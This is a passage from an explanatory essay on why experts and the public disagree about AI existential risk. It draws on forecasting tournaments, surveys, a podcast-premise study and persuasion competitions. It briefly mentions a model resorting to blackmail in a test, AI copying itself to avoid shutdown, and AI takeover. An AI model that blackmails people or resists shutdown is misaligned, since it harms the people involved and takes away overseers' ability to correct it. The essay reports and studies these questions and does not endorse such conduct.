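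Short texts had less effect on specialists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and gave each of them one of four readings at random. These included a piece by Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Only 21 percent of these experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, so most had plenty to learn about the argument. This is some evidence against the idea that people change their minds mainly because they have a lot to learn. The experts' knowledge of AI may have helped them find objections. One complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph.

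Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also found that experts who knew the safety literature better tended to be more worried. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, but those who were already worried are also more likely to study it.

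### Months of argument

Disagreement about existential risk can persist through long discussion, so what short versions leave out may not fully explain it. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament that offered 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks money for persuading one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

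The AI experts and the superforecasters remained far apart on AI. When asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the AI experts gave a median estimate of 12 percent and the superforecasters gave 2.13 percent, according to Hadshar.

The four-month discussion was less intensive than its length suggests. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* recall anonymous teammates, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because nobody could check the long-range forecasts for decades.

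It isn't clear which side should have changed its view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on the 38 shorter-range tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a more intensive study in April and May 2023, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, with 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said their changes had nothing to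 do with the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

An hour at Harvard moved newcomers by 12 percentage points, while 80 hours of work moved the sceptics by 0.02. But the institute chose people who already disagreed strongly, which made them more like Harvard's experts than its newcomers. The comparison suggests that the first version people hear may matter a great deal, because they have already formed an opinion by the time they hear a better one.

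Both groups of participants thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the worried group. They identified disagreements about how long AI would then take to become far more capable than people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would still be difficult, and how well society would respond. Most of these disagreements fall under alignment difficulty and disempowerment, the two premises that the short version of Carlsmith's argument left out.

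A popular account that omits the time frame can also make two groups with very different expectations for this century seem to nearly agree. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent.

The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. They said they would change their minds more readily if an organisation such as METR found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. One reader of the results suggested that the worried group relied on long arguments because predicting a break with the past takes more explaining than predicting more of the same. Another thought this was probably true, but replied that an argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to sway people with excellent forecasting records. Both points seem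 partly right, since the worried group's position needs a long argument, but that need doesn't make the argument more reliable.

### Which premises do people dispute?

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast said about AI risk from 2018 to early 2026. For each conclusion, they listed the premises, including unstated ones, and then looked for the points on which optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. They separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the two sides settled a more basic one.

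| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises about existential risk | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Many good AI systems could undo the damage done by a bad one | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | People have found countermeasures to earlier technologies | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

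The few remaining premises and disagreements were about definitions. The examples come from comparing the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are overstated, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible in the long run. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ on whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and on whether people could recover from a serious failure.

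In interviews lasting hours, guests stated about 91 percent of their facts but left almost a third of their claims about cause and effect unstated, across all the AI risks they discussed. Listeners therefore hear most of the evidence but have to fill in much of the reasoning that connects it to the conclusion, and the two sides disagree most about that reasoning. A news story has far less room than these interviews. If a journalist reports that a model resorted to blackmail in a test, hardly anyone will dispute it. Whether that behavior makes a takeover more likely depends on claims about cause and effect that the story probably won't include.

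Guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of experts, and a speaker might not accept a premise that a language model inferred. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 reasoning chains they checked, which supports the extraction but not every later step. Still, Koçak and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute, using very different methods, both concluded that people disagree mainly about how AI will develop and what it will do, and much less about values.

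### Numbers and stated uncertainty

None of these studies compared an argument that included its caveats with the same argument without them, so they can't show whether a speaker who admits to being unsure loses the audience's trust or gains some for honesty. MIRI may be right that a blunt message works better, but these studies don't establish it.

People's risk estimates seem to depend heavily on the form of the question. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages, a gap like that between 5 percent and one in 20 million. One commenter suspected that examples of very rare events in the odds version caused much of the drop. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less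 affected by the format, but the institute hadn't tested this.

Respondents to the Harvard survey chose from seven ranges, and only the lowest was below 5 percent. Somebody who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose the same answer as somebody who thought it was 4 percent. The middle range was labeled "roughly a coin flip", which might appeal to people with no idea of the risk. These answer options could have raised the estimates both before and after the talk, but they don't explain why the estimates were higher afterward.

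A single percentage can't show how much of the uncertainty is ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the example of a die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but it could be as high as four in six. CSET recommends giving both figures, calling the lower one "belief" and the higher one "plausibility". A speaker could do the same for AI by giving the lowest risk that the evidence supports and the highest that it can't rule out. This would be more informative than "about 5 percent" and hardly any longer.

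### Arguments written to persuade

In 2022, the *AI Safety Arguments Competition* offered $20,000 in prizes for paragraphs and one-liners about the importance of AI risk. The organisers wanted arguments for policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers, and planned to test the entries on each audience. They asked for "sound arguments that AI risk is real and important", so entries had to support that conclusion as well as be sound.

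One critic called the competition epistemically awful because it paid for arguments that were convincing rather than true, paid for only one side, and asked for one-liners. Defenders replied that the aim was to spread a conclusion, not to discover one, and that most movements have people working on slogans. Others objected that movements also do many things nobody should copy. One person proposed paying for the best arguments on both sides, but another said this would mean paying for the opposition's slogans. The original critic thought the competition might be worthwhile anyway and suggested rewarding quick, memorable explanations instead of persuasion.

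In a competition for persuasive lines, there is no reason to reward a caveat unless the audience finds it persuasive. One entry for policymakers gave the experts' average estimate of extinction this century as 10 to 20 percent, with a question mark in brackets after the figure. The question mark rightly showed that the figure was uncertain, but an editor who wanted a punchy line would have removed it first. Another entry compared AI to a meteor, which doesn't have to warn people before it destroys them. The comparison is a good answer to someone who thinks only a malicious machine could be dangerous, but it assumes that AI will destroy people.

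A one-liner can be fair if it explains a distinction and leaves the forecast to a longer text. One participant described most AI research as building machines that do what people say, and alignment research as building machines that do what people want. This description is too simple, since a machine can understand what people want and still not do it, but it doesn't make anyone think catastrophe is likely.

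The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, went further in May 2023 and published a single sentence, with no argument, calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to Kestin and Soares, hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

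The sentence contains no argument, so it can't omit a needed premise. It is testimony, and its force comes from the signatures. It is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks no serious person worries about AI, but it gives readers no way to judge whether the signatories are right. It also contains no probability or date, so people with very different estimates can all sign it. In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the sentence. About 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 93 percent of Soares's audience before he spoke.

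People can consistently support the statement while thinking extinction very unlikely, though a reporter might take the signatures to mean that hundreds of experts expect it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. But when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, they gave the largest share to AI.
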